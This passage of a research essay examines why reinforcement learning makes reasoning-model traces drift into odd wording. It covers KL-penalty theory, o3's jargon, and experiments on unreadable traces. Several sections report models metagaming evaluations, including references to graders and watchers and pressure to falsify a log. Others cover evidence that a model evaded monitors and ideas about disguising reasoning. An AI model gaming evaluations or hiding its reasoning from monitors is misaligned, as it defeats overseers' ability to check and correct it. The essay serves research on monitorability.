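An update away from the average failure therefore also moves the model towards the average success. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) applies this to groups in which every output is wrong. GRPO gets no training signal from such a group, because subtracting the group's average leaves every score at zero. If each output got a fixed negative score instead, the average update would make success more likely, even though the group contains no successful output to copy.

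A single update need not amount to conditioning. When training makes one wrong output less likely, other outputs must become more likely, but the wrong output doesn't determine which ones. The probability may be split among plain correct traces, other mistakes, and odd wording that nobody has yet sampled. Lowering the probability of an output also has no natural stopping point, because log probability has an upper limit of zero but no lower limit.

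Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, tested whether the negative scores matter. They trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on science questions, once with GRPO and once with a version that gave correct outputs a score of 1 and ignored the rest. The two trained models moved similarly far from the starting model for a given accuracy and forgot similar amounts of other tasks. Two methods that used outside examples instead of the model's own samples moved it further, and one of them also used negative scores. At this scale, pushing a model away from failures doesn't seem to be what moves it away from its starting distribution.

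### Without the penalty

Without the KL penalty, the objective in the worked example is just the success rate. A model that always answers correctly scores 1 whether it uses odd rather than plain wording 10%, 90% or 100% of the time, so nothing in the objective favors a return to plain wording.

In *Interactions with other approaches*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues describe RL without a penalty as an "infinite update", in which the model treats the observation as absolute truth. That is accurate for a penalty that shrinks towards zero, where the optimum keeps the 9 to 1 ratio. With a penalty of exactly zero, the optimum doesn't determine a ratio.

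Even a small positive penalty does little to protect the ratio. By the formula for *J*, a model that always succeeds but has reversed the ratio to 1 to 9 falls short of the optimum by

*β* × 0.8 ln 9 ≈ 1.76 *β*

At *β* = 0.001, this is less than 0.002 units of reward, or 0.2 percentage points of accuracy. A difference that small would matter only if a training run were very close to its optimum.

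The blog version of Korbak's paper, *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, shows samples from a model trained with a reward of 1 for any text containing the word "Paris", 0 for any other text, and no KL penalty. Conditioning would have produced ordinary sentences that mention Paris, usually once. The model instead mentioned Paris as often as possible, though extra mentions added no reward. This looks rather like o3's loops of "illusions", but the comparison is imperfect because mentioning Paris was directly rewarded and saying "illusions" was not.

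If the reward doesn't favour either wording, the outcome depends on the details of learning. Suppose a model has one adjustable score for each of the three kinds of output in the example, and its probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of those scores. Following the gradient of *p* then changes each score at the rate *π*(*y*)(*r*(*y*) − *p*). This rate is 0.09 × 0.9 = 0.081 for plain wording and 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009 for odd wording, so plain wording becomes even more likely relative to odd wording. If training continues in small steps until the model succeeds 99% of the time, the ratio grows from 9 to 1 to about 240 to 1. This is not conditioning, which would keep the ratio at 9 to 1, and it is not drift, because it favours plain wording. But the same feedback would favour odd wording if chance sampling had ever made it the more likely of the two.

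Shenfeld and colleagues argue that RL inherently tends towards the conditional answer. Discarding a model's failures gives the distribution closest to that model, in KL divergence, among all those that always succeed. They treat each round of RL as moving to that distribution and then fitting the network to it as closely as possible. They prove that, under certain conditions on the family of models, this process ends at the successful model closest to the starting one. In our example, that would preserve the 9 to 1 ratio without any penalty.

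They acknowledge that neural networks don't generally meet those conditions. They also extend the theorem to imperfect fits whose errors add up to a finite total, but this extension looks too strong. A single bad step that turned a ratio of 9 to 1 into 1 to 9 would have a finite error, and perfect steps from then on would preserve the reversed ratio.

The experiments in *RL's Razor* are more persuasive than the theorem. In one, a small network was rewarded for labeling a handwritten digit with any digit of the same parity. For a picture of a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 earned the same reward, so choosing among them is much like choosing a wording. RL without a KL penalty kept the network closer to its original output distribution than supervised training on arbitrary correct labels did, but not as close as possible. A network trained on labels drawn from the nearest fully correct distribution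 forgot less than the RL network. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) likewise attributes RL's resistance to forgetting to training on the model's own samples, not to KL penalties.

Even without a penalty, each update keeps the model close to its current state, because the model learns only from text that it already produces. These experiments don't show how far many such updates can move a model over a long training run. Shenfeld and colleagues say that the behaviour of much larger models is still unknown.

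### Moving references and unfinished runs

During training, developers can replace the KL penalty's reference model with a recent version of the model itself. If every stage reached its optimum, this would do no harm to the ratio. After *n* stages the result would be

*π*<sub>*n*</sub>(*y*) ∝ *π*<sub>0</sub>(*y*) e<sup>*n* *r*(*y*)/*β*</sup>

which is the same as one stage with a penalty *n* times smaller. Real stages stop short. Suppose the ratio has slipped from 9 to 1 to 5 to 1 when the developers replace the reference. From then on the penalty discourages any move back to 9 to 1 just as it discourages a move further away.

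A commenter on *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference* observed that PPO, a widely used RL algorithm, can work without an explicit penalty because it limits how much the model changes in one update. That limit is relative to the model just before the update, so it controls how fast the model changes but not where it ends up.

Developers can also stop training once the model reaches a chosen distance from the base model. Hubinger and colleagues don't think the convergence result holds then, though they suspect the difference may not matter much in practice. They cite an experiment by other researchers that compared explicit penalties with stopping at the same distance. The penalties improved the score from a learned reward model but not the true quality. The experiment measured how good the outputs were, not their wording, which can differ greatly between models at the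 same distance. In the worked example, a model 1.66 nats from the base could be correct 88% of the time with the 9 to 1 ratio intact, or correct half the time and never in plain wording.

Hubinger and colleagues also discuss mode collapse, where a model settles on one successful way of answering and neglects others that are equally good. They note that a model fully trained with a KL penalty shouldn't do this, and they take mode collapse as a sign that trained models may depart from the theory in other ways too.

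The network may also be unable to condition exactly, because, as Korbak and colleagues point out, there may be no setting of its weights that produces the posterior. The token-by-token formula helps show why. To follow it, the network would have to compute at every token how likely each possible continuation was to end in a correct answer, which for a hard problem can be nearly as difficult as solving it.

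Tools create another gap between training on reward and conditioning. The derivation assumed that the model writes the whole output, but a model that searches the web gets part of its text from outside. Suppose it can phrase a query in a usual way or in an odd way, which it initially uses 1% of the time, and that the search results lead to success 50% of the time after the usual phrasing and 51% after the odd one. Conditioning on success would raise the odd phrasing from 1% to 1.02%. However, the model can't control which results come back, so the penalized optimum multiplies each phrasing's probability by e raised to its *average* reward divided by *β*. At *β* = 0.001, the odd phrasing goes from 1% to 99.6%. The frequency ceiling, which would limit the increase to about twofold here, no longer applies. A slight practical advantage can therefore override a strong preference in ordinary text,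 even when training includes a KL penalty and reaches its optimum.

### Which recipes keep a KL term?

Some commenters on Korbak's post thought a model should abandon its original distribution. One argued that the best action is usually not random, that staying close to web text is a hack, and that developers who want varied outputs should reward variety. Someone replied in the same thread that the disagreement comes from whether you want the model to be "a decision-maker acting in a world" or a model of a probability distribution over texts.

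For mathematical reasoning, many developers have in effect chosen to train a decision-maker. Lambert describes the KL penalty's recent history as "dropped, now creeping back". Recipes that train on self-contained mathematics problems usually set *β* to zero, since their developers consider a program that checks answers hard to exploit. His examples, all from 2025, are Magistral from the French company Mistral, Open-Reasoner-Zero and Skywork OR-1. The theorem about the optimum doesn't apply to any of these. Any continuity they have with the base model must come from starting with it, training on their own samples, and the point at which training stops.

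The penalty is returning in training for long, multi-step tasks, where samples are often slightly out of date by the time the model learns from them. Lambert's example is Composer 2, from the coding company Cursor. The penalty is used there to keep training stable, not to keep traces readable.

Some training recipes influence the wording more directly by penalizing switches between languages within a trace. Lambert lists DeepSeek-R1 and Magistral among them. The penalty favors keeping an English trace in English, but it wouldn't discourage "marinade" or "overshadow", which are English words.

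Even where developers keep a KL penalty, it doesn't always favour ordinary text. If the reference model is a reasoning model that already writes in a drifted idiom, the penalty helps preserve that idiom.

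## How far has the wording moved, and what moved it?

*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) gives the most precise figures on drifted wording. It compares the words in the traces of OpenAI's o3 with web text from around 2017. o3 used "marinade" about 8,300 times as often as the web text did on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and about 6,900 times as often on tests of whether it would deceive its overseers. It used "overshadow" up to 60,000 times as often.

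1a3orn suspected that the published o3 transcripts were perhaps the strangest in a thousand, but dropped that estimate after another commenter pointed to these counts. The odd words are common, and more common on science questions than in the safety tests that supplied the best-known examples.

Conditioning a model on correct answers can multiply a word's frequency by at most 1/P(success). GPQA questions have four options, so a base model that picked one at random would succeed a quarter of the time. Conditioning could then make "marinade" at most four times as common on those questions. The starting model would already have had to use the word about 2,100 times as often as it appears in web text to reach o3's rate. The figure for "overshadow" is about 15,000. Longer or shorter traces could change these numbers somewhat, but hardly by a factor of a thousand.

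However, the right baseline is what o3's starting model wrote when given the same questions, not web text, and OpenAI hasn't published that. "Marinade" would probably be rarer in an ordinary base model's answers to organic chemistry questions than on the web, which is full of recipes. But if the starting model had already trained on traces from an earlier reasoning model, it could have learned to use the word often from them. So either something other than conditioning made these words common, or they were already common before o3's RL began.

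### Familiar words with new referents

Word counts can miss changes in meaning. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a post on OpenAI's alignment research blog, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) tracked the words "reward", "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" through part of o3's RL on capabilities, before any safety training. At each stage they tested the model in five invented scenarios, including an impossible coding task and a survey whose answers go to a safety board, and checked whether each word referred to something inside or outside the scenario. A scoreboard counts as inside if it belongs to a game in the scenario and outside if it grades the model's performance.

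Early in training the model rarely used these words. Later it used them more often, and a growing share of the uses referred to something outside the story. Schoen and Nitishinskaya needed extensive manual review to find such terms, because "aggregator" doesn't stand out as "overshadow" does. That makes them more troublesome for anyone reading traces to catch cheating, who could easily mistake a worry about the aggregator for a remark about software.

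Some other results suggest that what the model reasoned about changed along with this vocabulary. In one scenario, which pressures the model to falsify a log, talk of graders and oversight rose steadily while the traces stayed about the same length. In another, the model is told that it is being evaluated and that a high score will block its deployment. References to evaluation rose during training in that version but not in one where a *low* score would block deployment, whereas a mere habit of phrasing would probably have appeared in both.

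According to Schoen and Nitishinskaya, the model also seems to use "Redwood", the name of an AI safety research organization, for nearly anything to do with AI safety or evaluation. In the same five scenarios, "Redwood" appeared more often than "OpenAI", with a peak rate of about once in 3,000 tokens. METR, which tests AI models, noticed that GPT-5 sometimes recognized an evaluation but wrongly attributed it to organizations such as Redwood Research.

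People often extend words this way, as when a brand name comes to mean any vacuum cleaner. 1a3orn argues that the new jargon is far from a new language, and that bored nine-year-olds could invent more in five minutes. Schoen replies that nobody is claiming it is a new language, and that the meanings have changed more than 1a3orn allows. The evidence seems to support both. The new meanings are close to the old ones, as we would expect from a text predictor, but they kept shifting while training rewarded only results.

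### Later OpenAI models

A second measurement is the share of reasoning tokens in a non-Latin script. Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, found that this share was 0.55% for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), quoted by the blogger thezvi in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, reports this result and compares it with 0.016% for GPT-5 and 0.012% for a version of GPT-5.2. The share for GPT-5.3-Codex is about 34 times that of GPT-5 and 46 times that of the GPT-5.2 version.

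According to Apollo, the foreign words often made sense in context as replacements for English ones. They were more frequent when the reasoning had degraded into repetitive loops. The rate of foreign words may therefore combine substitutions like those a bilingual writer would make with the effects of a malfunction. The rate also shows no steady trend, since it fell slightly from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 before it jumped.

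The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the GPT-6 Astra model card, which describes a "substantial decrease" from previous models in how well monitors can read the model's traces. At most output lengths, Astra was significantly harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says in its safety overview that it has seen no evidence of steganography, meaning reasoning hidden inside ordinary text about something else. The findings that Astra could evade monitors come largely from tests that instructed it to do so.

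None of this measures drift. A trace in perfect English can leave out the step that a monitor is looking for, and a monitor can follow a badly drifted trace if it can interpret the jargon. Astra's use of looped Transformers is also separate from drift. These pass their internal state through the same layers repeatedly, so the model can do more work between one written token and the next. Experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) were worried that other companies would copy and extend the technique, not that it necessarily made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor.

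### Shorthand that saves nothing

The best case that odd wording comes from human text is 1a3orn's 2026 analysis of DeepSeek V3.2. The analysis used puzzles about the order of events, with each event named after an animal. Such puzzles are easy to generate in unlimited numbers, and the model is very unlikely to have seen any particular one.

V3.2's traces begin in nearly complete sentences and become terser as they go on, dropping verbs, particularly forms of "to be", and the spaces after commas. DeepSeek penalized length in training, so this looks like a private code that RL developed to save tokens. If it is, it should at least use fewer tokens than full sentences would.

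Mostly it doesn't. The model abbreviates the animals' names, and 1a3orn ran the abbreviations through a tokenizer:

| Full word | Tokens | Abbreviation | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | Dg | 2 |
| Fish | 1 | Fs | 2 |
| Cat | 1 | Ct | 1 |
| Bird | 1 | Bd | 1 |

A passage of the model's shorthand took 92 tokens, while the same passage with the words written out in full took 89. The abbreviations probably come from human writing, where they save effort with a pen or keyboard. In this passage, a token's likelihood in ordinary text seems to have influenced the wording more than its usefulness did.

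The model also sometimes slips into Chinese, despite a reward for keeping to one language. The Chinese usually makes sense, as with 至少, "at least". Occasionally a character is wrong, as in one trace that has 也不知到 instead of 也不知道, roughly "don't know either". The last characters, 到 and 道, are both pronounced *dào*, so people who type Chinese by spelling out its sounds on a Latin keyboard easily pick the wrong one. V3.2 doesn't type this way, so it almost certainly learned the mistake from text that people had typed.

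The typo is strong evidence of where that phrase came from but weaker evidence about the model as a whole, because the policy account also treats readable wording as left over from pretraining. The token counts are stronger evidence about the model, because they concern a choice that affects the reward. But three extra tokens in 92 is a small difference, which a mild length penalty might never remove, and the counts come from a single passage. Dropping verbs does save tokens, so part of the shorthand could be an adaptation to the penalty.

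1a3orn has read hundreds of traces from open models and says that their odd wording always imitates human shorthand, but makes an exception for early OpenAI reasoning models. Those models' traces contain the phrase "vantage parted illusions", which nobody has found in people's notes.

### Mixed languages and lucky gibberish

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the clearest case of training that neither rewarded nor penalized wording. Its base model was trained mostly on English and Chinese text. If a Chinese phrase leads to the right answer as often as an English one, a reward for correct answers does not discourage the model from switching languages partway through a thought.

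When DeepSeek trained R1 itself, it first gave the base model several thousand readable examples of reasoning. It also added a reward for language consistency,

*r*<sub>lang</sub> = (words in the target language) / (all words in the trace)

Rewarding the model for keeping to one language made the traces more readable and slightly lowered performance. The drop doesn't show that mixing languages helped R1-Zero think, or that RL had produced a more efficient way of writing. 1a3orn points out that the same drop would appear if the model were copying, word for word, the notes of a bilingual mathematician, because the reward would penalize those too. Adding any second goal to training can also slightly reduce performance on the first.

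Meta's report on CWM, its open-weight model for code, describes how RL can spread real gibberish. Early in RL, gibberish usually earns less reward and becomes rarer. Later it can become more common if some outputs containing it happen to succeed and training reinforces them. Meta saw this especially in agentic software engineering, where the model works through a long series of edits and commands.

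DeepSeek's scoring rule shows how strong such an accident can be. Suppose that one of sixteen attempts at a hard problem succeeds, and that it happens to contain a stretch of nonsense. The average reward is 1/16 and the standard deviation about 0.24, so the successful attempt scores

(1 − 0.0625) / 0.242 ≈ +3.9

and each of the others about −0.26. When four attempts out of sixteen succeeded, each scored only +1.7. So the harder the problem, the more a lone success counts, nonsense included. Over many problems the accidents should average out, unless gibberish really does go with success or an early run of luck makes it frequent enough to keep turning up in winning samples. The second possibility is the kind of feedback that conditioning excludes.

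### Trying to produce drift on purpose

*Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, a project from the autumn 2025 round of the SPAR research programme, tried to make small models drift. The experimenters took two models, of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, that had learned to reason from R1's outputs, and trained them further on mathematics problems with GRPO. They varied the sampling temperature, the KL term and the length the reward favoured.

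Temperature controls how often sampling picks unlikely tokens. At temperature *T*, the program raises each token's probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one sensible token has nearly all the probability and 150,000 others each have a hundred-millionth. The program draws one of the others about 0.15% of the time at a temperature of 1, 10% at 1.3, and 41% at 1.5. Real distributions are less tidy, but the steep rise is typical.

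On school arithmetic, training at 1.5 with an extra reward for unpredictable text produced traces full of strange tokens, while accuracy held steady or rose. One problem is to find how many weeks Carrie must babysit, at $80 a week, to buy an $800 phone if she trades in her old one for $240. The trace contains the correct steps, $800 − $240 = $560 and $560 / $80 = 7 weeks, but between them are bits of computer code, emoji and words from several unrelated languages. At 1.3, or without the extra reward, few or no strange tokens appeared. On a larger and harder set of problems, they eventually appeared without the extra reward, and the experimenters don't know why.

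Some strange tokens recurred across runs that began from different random seeds, including "Schedulers", "Illuminate" and a Chinese phrase for "does not mean". This suggests that something in the starting model makes some strange tokens more likely to survive than others, since tokens that survived by chance alone should have differed between runs. The experimenters proposed measuring how probable the recurring tokens were in the starting model, which would also be a good test for "marinade".

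Besides ordinary KL penalties, the SPAR project tried negative ones, from −0.001 to −0.1, which reward the model for moving away from its reference model. The models often solved the problem in ordinary English and then added a long tail of repeated symbols, although negative penalties should have produced drifted reasoning if it were an easy route to reward. In one trace, the model adds up a week of after-work activities, correctly gets 8 hours, and eventually fills the page with exclamation marks and dollar signs. Writing nonsense after the calculation earns the divergence reward without risking the answer.

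Even this depended on temperature. At a temperature of 0.3, models trained with a KL coefficient of −0.05 often remained fully readable after two passes through the training problems. They could be rewarded for strange text only if sampling first produced some. So dropping the KL penalty removes an obstacle to drift but doesn't itself produce unusual text.

The length experiments were meant to make the models compress their reasoning. The reward was roughly

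*r* = (1 if correct, otherwise 0) − *α* | *n* − *n*<sub>target</sub> |

where *n* is the number of tokens, *n*<sub>target</sub> the budget and *α* the cost of each token above or below it. In a short run that mixed budgets of 10 and 500 tokens, the 7-billion-parameter model cut its responses to about 270 tokens on the 10-token problems and still got 86.5% right, against 88.8% with the larger budget.

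After longer training with a 50-token budget, the model had learned to write 50 tokens and had more or less stopped calculating. In one problem, A runs 200 metres in 18 seconds and beats B by 7 seconds, and the model had to work out the winning margin in metres. B covers 144 metres in A's time, so the answer is 56. The model wrote that the speeds and the time difference are known, then gave the answer as 14 three times. In another run, which lowered the budget gradually, accuracy fell from a peak of 80% to 47%. The experimenters found no good example of compressed reasoning that was unreadable and still worked.

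Pressure to write *more* may be the greater danger. A commenter on the post had trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to forecast events and saw its traces shrink, apparently because reasoning didn't help. The commenter then penalized traces outside a certain length. A window of 600 tokens, give or take 400, produced normal traces. Around 1,000 they became strange, and around 1,600, their original length, they were complete gibberish. The traces degraded faster at higher temperatures. This report is informal and the commenter had deleted the logs, but a plausible explanation is that when a model has to fill a thousand tokens and has nothing useful to put in them, the reward doesn't depend on which tokens it writes.

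These were small models, trained lightly on mostly easy problems. The results show that RL can leave a lot of junk in a trace when sampling produces it, but they don't reproduce the way "watchers" gradually acquired a new use.

### Loops that came after safety training

The long repetitions in o3's traces, such as "disclaim disclaim illusions", seem to have become common after its jargon did. Schoen later arranged the release of a few transcripts from the end of o3's capabilities training, before safety training. In these, "myself" and other words typical of o3's traces are already frequent, and "illusions" appears in odd places, but the repeated strings are much rarer than in the finished model. Schoen concludes that the worst examples seem to be a direct result of safety training, and was surprised by this, having understood from OpenAI that this stage had little effect on readability.

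Part of that safety training was supervised fine-tuning on reasoning traces, which is ordinary next-token training on examples. If Schoen is right about the cause, the text that looks least like text prediction became common only after a stage that included next-token training. Nobody outside OpenAI knows why. The example traces could have contained some repetition, or the new training could have disrupted patterns that RL had established.

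The timing also counts against 1a3orn's guess that RL rewards long runs of filler. If such rewards were the main cause, the runs should already have been common at the end of capabilities training. The guess could still hold for shorter bursts, and a few released transcripts are a small sample.

### Styles passed from model to model

GPT-5's traces share "marinade", "illusions" and "overshadow" with o3's. Two independent RL runs would be very unlikely to arrive at the same words. 1a3orn suspects that OpenAI trained the GPT-5 models partly on o3's traces during midtraining, the stage between pretraining and RL. GPT-5 and o3 could also share a base model, or GPT-5 could be a further-trained o3. OpenAI hasn't said whether any of these explanations is correct.

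If 1a3orn is right, GPT-5 is a real case of a student that learned to predict another model's traces. The continuation account would then be literally true of GPT-5's strangest vocabulary, even if it is false of the same words in o3. This would hold at least until GPT-5's own RL changed the vocabulary further.

One commenter asked why a developer wouldn't filter out the unreadable traces before training. If nearly all of o3's traces contain some odd wording, as the counts suggest, a strict filter would leave little to train on.

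Models can also inherit readable habits from their predecessors. According to the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist's summary of Anthropic's statements, the company stopped directly supervising traces during RL with Claude 4.5, but still started those models off by training them on traces from earlier Claudes. Their reasoning was no less readable than their predecessors'. nostalgebraist takes this as a sign that training a model on readable traces first can help keep its reasoning readable through later RL.

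### Is drift the default?

Schoen believes that outcome-based RL changes the meanings of words unless developers train the traces to stay readable. He compares the traces to a person's private notes, which grow harder for others to follow without becoming a new language. R1-Zero's traces mixed languages and were hard to read. CWM's developers saw gibberish increase. The vocabulary in o3's traces shifted before any safety training, and GPT-5.3-Codex's traces introduced foreign scripts.

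nostalgebraist thinks that o3 is the exception. Traces from Gemini, Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and several other families are much closer to ordinary English. Some of those models are more capable than o3, and some probably had far more RL. If drift were the normal result, somebody else should have matched o3 by following a simple recipe and not worrying about readability. R1-Zero came close to being that recipe, and nostalgebraist recalls its traces as much more readable than o3's. On this view, performance hardly constrains the wording, which depends on the model that RL starts from and on untidy details of the training.

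1a3orn largely agrees, and thinks o3's repetitions come from flawed training and would disappear with better methods. 1a3orn counts only two independent pieces of evidence for wording that truly resembles a new language. One is the line of models from o3 to GPT-5, which counts once because the models are so closely related. The other is Jose's study of unreadable traces in open models, though much of the unreadability in R1's traces disappeared when nostalgebraist reran the experiment with a different hosting service.

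Schoen's main reply is that the models with readable traces are weak evidence, because outsiders don't know what the developers did to those traces. RL could produce readable reasoning on its own, or the developers could have trained on the wording. Recent OpenAI traces look cleaner, which 1a3orn attributes to OpenAI fixing a flaw, while Schoen suspects that OpenAI put pressure on the traces. Anthropic disclosed that it had accidentally let graders see the reasoning in some of its training, so there may have been some pressure even on the traces of models it meant to leave alone.

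nostalgebraist objects that this makes the theory impossible to refute. An unreadable trace supports it, and a readable one only shows that somebody must have intervened. Moreover, the one intervention on o3's traces that outsiders know something about seems to have made them worse. Schoen answers that this runs together two kinds of training. Fine-tuning on example traces increased o3's repetition, but RL that scores the traces themselves for sounding helpful and harmless would push towards pleasant English, possibly at the price of hiding things.

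What the public knows about each model's training explains why the argument stalled:

| Models | Known influences on the traces | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | A template and a reward for tags, nothing for wording | Mixed languages, poor readability by DeepSeek's account |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Length penalty and language-consistency reward | Terse notes with occasional Chinese |
| o3 | Capabilities RL, then safety training with example traces; midtraining unknown | Shifted meanings first, long loops later |
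| GPT-5 and successors | Possible training on o3's traces, unconfirmed | Many of o3's words, at least in GPT-5 |
| Claude 4.5 and later | Earlier Claudes' traces; some accidental exposure to graders | Readable English |
| Gemini and Grok | Unknown | Readable, in nostalgebraist's experience |

The evidence supports the weaker form of Schoen's claim well. The wording drifted in both R1-Zero and o3 before safety training, where developers are known to have left it alone. But it drifted by very different amounts, which is hard to explain if outcome-based RL naturally leads models to the same kind of wording. Mild drift seems common, while "marinade" seems peculiar to OpenAI's models.

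A conditioned predictor keeps the proportions of its base model, but a policy would also tend to keep its initial habits if nothing in training pushed it to change its wording. So the starting point could matter as much as nostalgebraist believes without favouring the continuation account. The predictor and the policy differ when a strange word affects the result, and we can't tell whether it does from how often "marinade" appears.

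## Do the strange tokens help the model reach its answer?

If "marinade" helps o3 think, o3 should do worse without it. 1a3orn suggests six causes of strange wording, which may well act together. If someone deletes the strange words and makes the model answer from what is left, these causes imply different results. 1a3orn states the expected result for a new language, spandrels and context refresh. The results for the causes marked with an asterisk are inferred from 1a3orn's description.

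| Cause | What the strange words are | Effect of deleting them | Account it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| New language | Terms that make reasoning more efficient | Large loss of accuracy | Policy |
| Spandrels | Habits that happened to accompany success | Little or none | Neither |
| Context refresh | Filler that gets the model out of a rut | Some loss, at least over repeated attempts | Policy |
| Obfuscation* | Disguises for thoughts that people might object to | Loss wherever a disguised word carries a needed step | Policy, weakly |
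| Natural drift* | Working vocabulary of a dialect that wandered at random | The same loss as deleting ordinary words | Continuation, weakly |
| Conflicting habits* | Debris from two learned routines that interfere | None, or a small gain | Neither |

If the strange tokens are a new language or a way to refresh the context, that favours the policy account, because they would be there for their effect on later steps. This isn't conclusive, since a predictor conditioned on success also makes helpful words more common, up to the ceiling. Natural drift points towards text prediction, because the words would still carry meaning as ordinary words do, and replacing each with its English equivalent should not make the answers worse. But a policy rewarded only for its answers could drift in the same way.

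If the strange tokens are meant to obscure the reasoning, that suggests a policy that picks words for their effect on a reader, though a text predictor could also be continuing a character with something to hide. 1a3orn doubts that obfuscation is the cause, because a reward that ignores the trace gives no incentive to disguise it, and the strange words o3 uses most are more common on science questions than in tests of deception. The tokens could also come from conflicting habits, as when a distracted person puts the milk in the cupboard and the cereal in the fridge. Such conflicts could occur in any trained network, and should show up mostly on unusual questions.

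A word's role can also change during training. 1a3orn imagines a word that starts as a spandrel, a by-product with no function, then survives because it happens to refresh the context, and eventually becomes part of the reasoning. A deletion test would then give different results at different stages.

### How a useless word survives training

Caleb Biddulph calls useless reasoning left over from training "vestigial", by analogy with organs left over from evolution. He argues that because RL gives every token in an output the same credit, a useless word can spread by chance, as with the gibberish in Meta's code model. More interestingly, the word can also be left over from a time when it was useful.

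Biddulph's example is a model that learns to approve or deny loans according to a hidden rule, such as always approving Canadians. Early in training, a trace that mentions the applicant's nationality makes the right verdict more likely, so training reinforces the mention. Later the network learns to get from the application to the verdict in a single step. The mention no longer helps, but nothing penalizes it, so it stays. At Biddulph's request, Andy Arditi made a fully trained loan model answer without reasoning. The model mostly gave the same verdicts, with a small drop in accuracy.

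A length penalty should remove much of this residue, and Biddulph agrees. A KL penalty instead rewards a model for behaving like the policy it started from. A commenter on 1a3orn's post describes a simulated lunar lander that started from a random policy and, because of this penalty, keeps firing its rockets after landing. A language model starts out producing ordinary text, so by the same logic its useless stretches should look *more* like ordinary text than its useful ones. The KL penalty is therefore a poor explanation for "illusions illusions".

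Arun Jose, who had studied unreadable traces in open models, used "vestigial" slightly differently. He thought the strange words might carry no reasoning themselves but still trigger some in the network. In a comment on 1a3orn's post, he said he expected removing the words to reduce accuracy, though not by much.

### Cutting the trace where it becomes unreadable

Jose's 2025 study covered fourteen models. Ten were reasoning models: DeepSeek-R1, R1-Zero, Alibaba's QwQ and Qwen3-235B, and six Claude models. The others were DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and two models trained to imitate R1. Jose gave the models questions from GPQA Diamond, a subset of the graduate-level science questions, without the multiple-choice options. OpenAI's GPT-4o then scored each trace in pieces of about 5,000 characters, giving higher scores to text that was harder to read.

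Every reasoning model outside the Claude family sometimes wrote unreadable text but always returned to readable prose for the answer. DeepSeek-V3, the starting point for both R1 models, almost never wrote unreadable text. Such text tended to come late in the trace and was more common on harder questions, even after Jose allowed for their longer traces.

He then tested whether QwQ used this text. He cut each trace at the first piece that scored 6 or more, gave the model only what came before, and made it answer immediately. Wrong answers rose by 36%. Splitting the traces into 500-character pieces, which should discard less of the readable text, gave similar results.

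QwQ was not consistently right more often when its traces were stranger, which counts against the idea that the strange wording was a better way to think. Jose sampled 100 traces per question and compared each one's legibility with whether its answer was correct. The stranger traces did better on some questions and worse on others. The average correlation was *r* = 0.061, and a correlation of that size accounts for less than half a percent of the variation. He concluded that the unreadable text probably did something for the model, but that readable text could have done it as well. He thought an efficient hidden code was unlikely.

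The cutting experiment has a serious flaw, which a commenter on the study pointed out. Imagine that a model works out Sarah's bill like this:

> 3 × $4 = $12, marinade marinade, 2 × $2 = $4, marinade, $12 + $4 = $16

Cutting the trace at the first "marinade" leaves only the price of the notebooks, so the model will probably get the total wrong, even though deleting just the three "marinades" would leave the whole calculation intact. The experiment removes everything after the first nonsensical passage, including any sensible steps, so a drop in accuracy doesn't show that the nonsense was useful.

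The commenter expected that a capable model could remove only the nonsense without much harm. Jose replied that models are bad at identifying which words matter. In one of his examples, the words "three product calculation" appeared among gibberish, and the correct answer was three. When he asked a Claude model to explain the passage, it responded only that it was confused.

Cutting a perfectly readable trace is costly too. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) found almost no loss of accuracy when models kept the first 75% of their reasoning, but only about half of the originally correct answers survived when they kept the first 25%. On harder problems the cost is greater. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, cut traces that Qwen3-32B had written for the 2024 American competition problems:

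| Part of the trace kept | Answer already stated in that part | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| First 25% | 15.8% | 13.3% |
| First 50% | 38.3% | 33.3% |
| First 75% | 68.3% | 60.0% |

The model's score was about the highest it could have reached by copying an answer it had already written. Some of Jose's 36% may therefore come from cuts that fell before QwQ had stated its answer. Measuring how much would require cutting readable traces at the same points.

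### A fault in the hosting

The study also had a problem that was not visible in the traces. Jose had used R1 through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to companies that run open models, and one company, Targon, had handled every R1 request. nostalgebraist, who had used R1 a lot and found its traces fluent, reran the experiment with a different company, Novita, and reported the results in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*. Both runs used the same code and the same hundred questions, with three samples of each.

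| | Targon (Jose) | Novita (rerun) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean illegibility score | 4.31 | 2.28 |
| Correct | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partially correct | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect | 40.3% | 28.8% |

No trace from Novita scored above 5, whereas the paper had reported scores above 7 for 29.4% of R1's traces, including one that contained "Mom likes y'all base abstracts tot tern a and one". nostalgebraist calls such text "token soup". It looks like a random draw from the whole vocabulary, quite unlike o3's repeated favourites. A badly configured server can produce it in answers as well as in traces.

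Targon's lower accuracy suggests that it, rather than Novita, was running R1 improperly. On the questions where Targon's traces were worst, with an average score of 7 or more, 78% of Targon's answers were wrong, against 48% of Novita's. The questions were the same for both, so difficulty can't explain the gap, and both companies seem to have used the same compressed version of the weights.

Jose found the rerun convincing and agreed that his paper doesn't support some of its claims. He said the grader had inflated some scores for text that was readable but hard to follow. He also said he should have checked each company's accuracy before trusting its traces.

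He did object to one inference, on the grounds that unreadable reasoning could do worse than readable reasoning and still be better than none. nostalgebraist agreed, and said "not helping" had meant not helping compared with what R1 could achieve if it had to stay readable. nostalgebraist suspects that Targon's gibberish was also no better than stopping early, but hasn't tested this.

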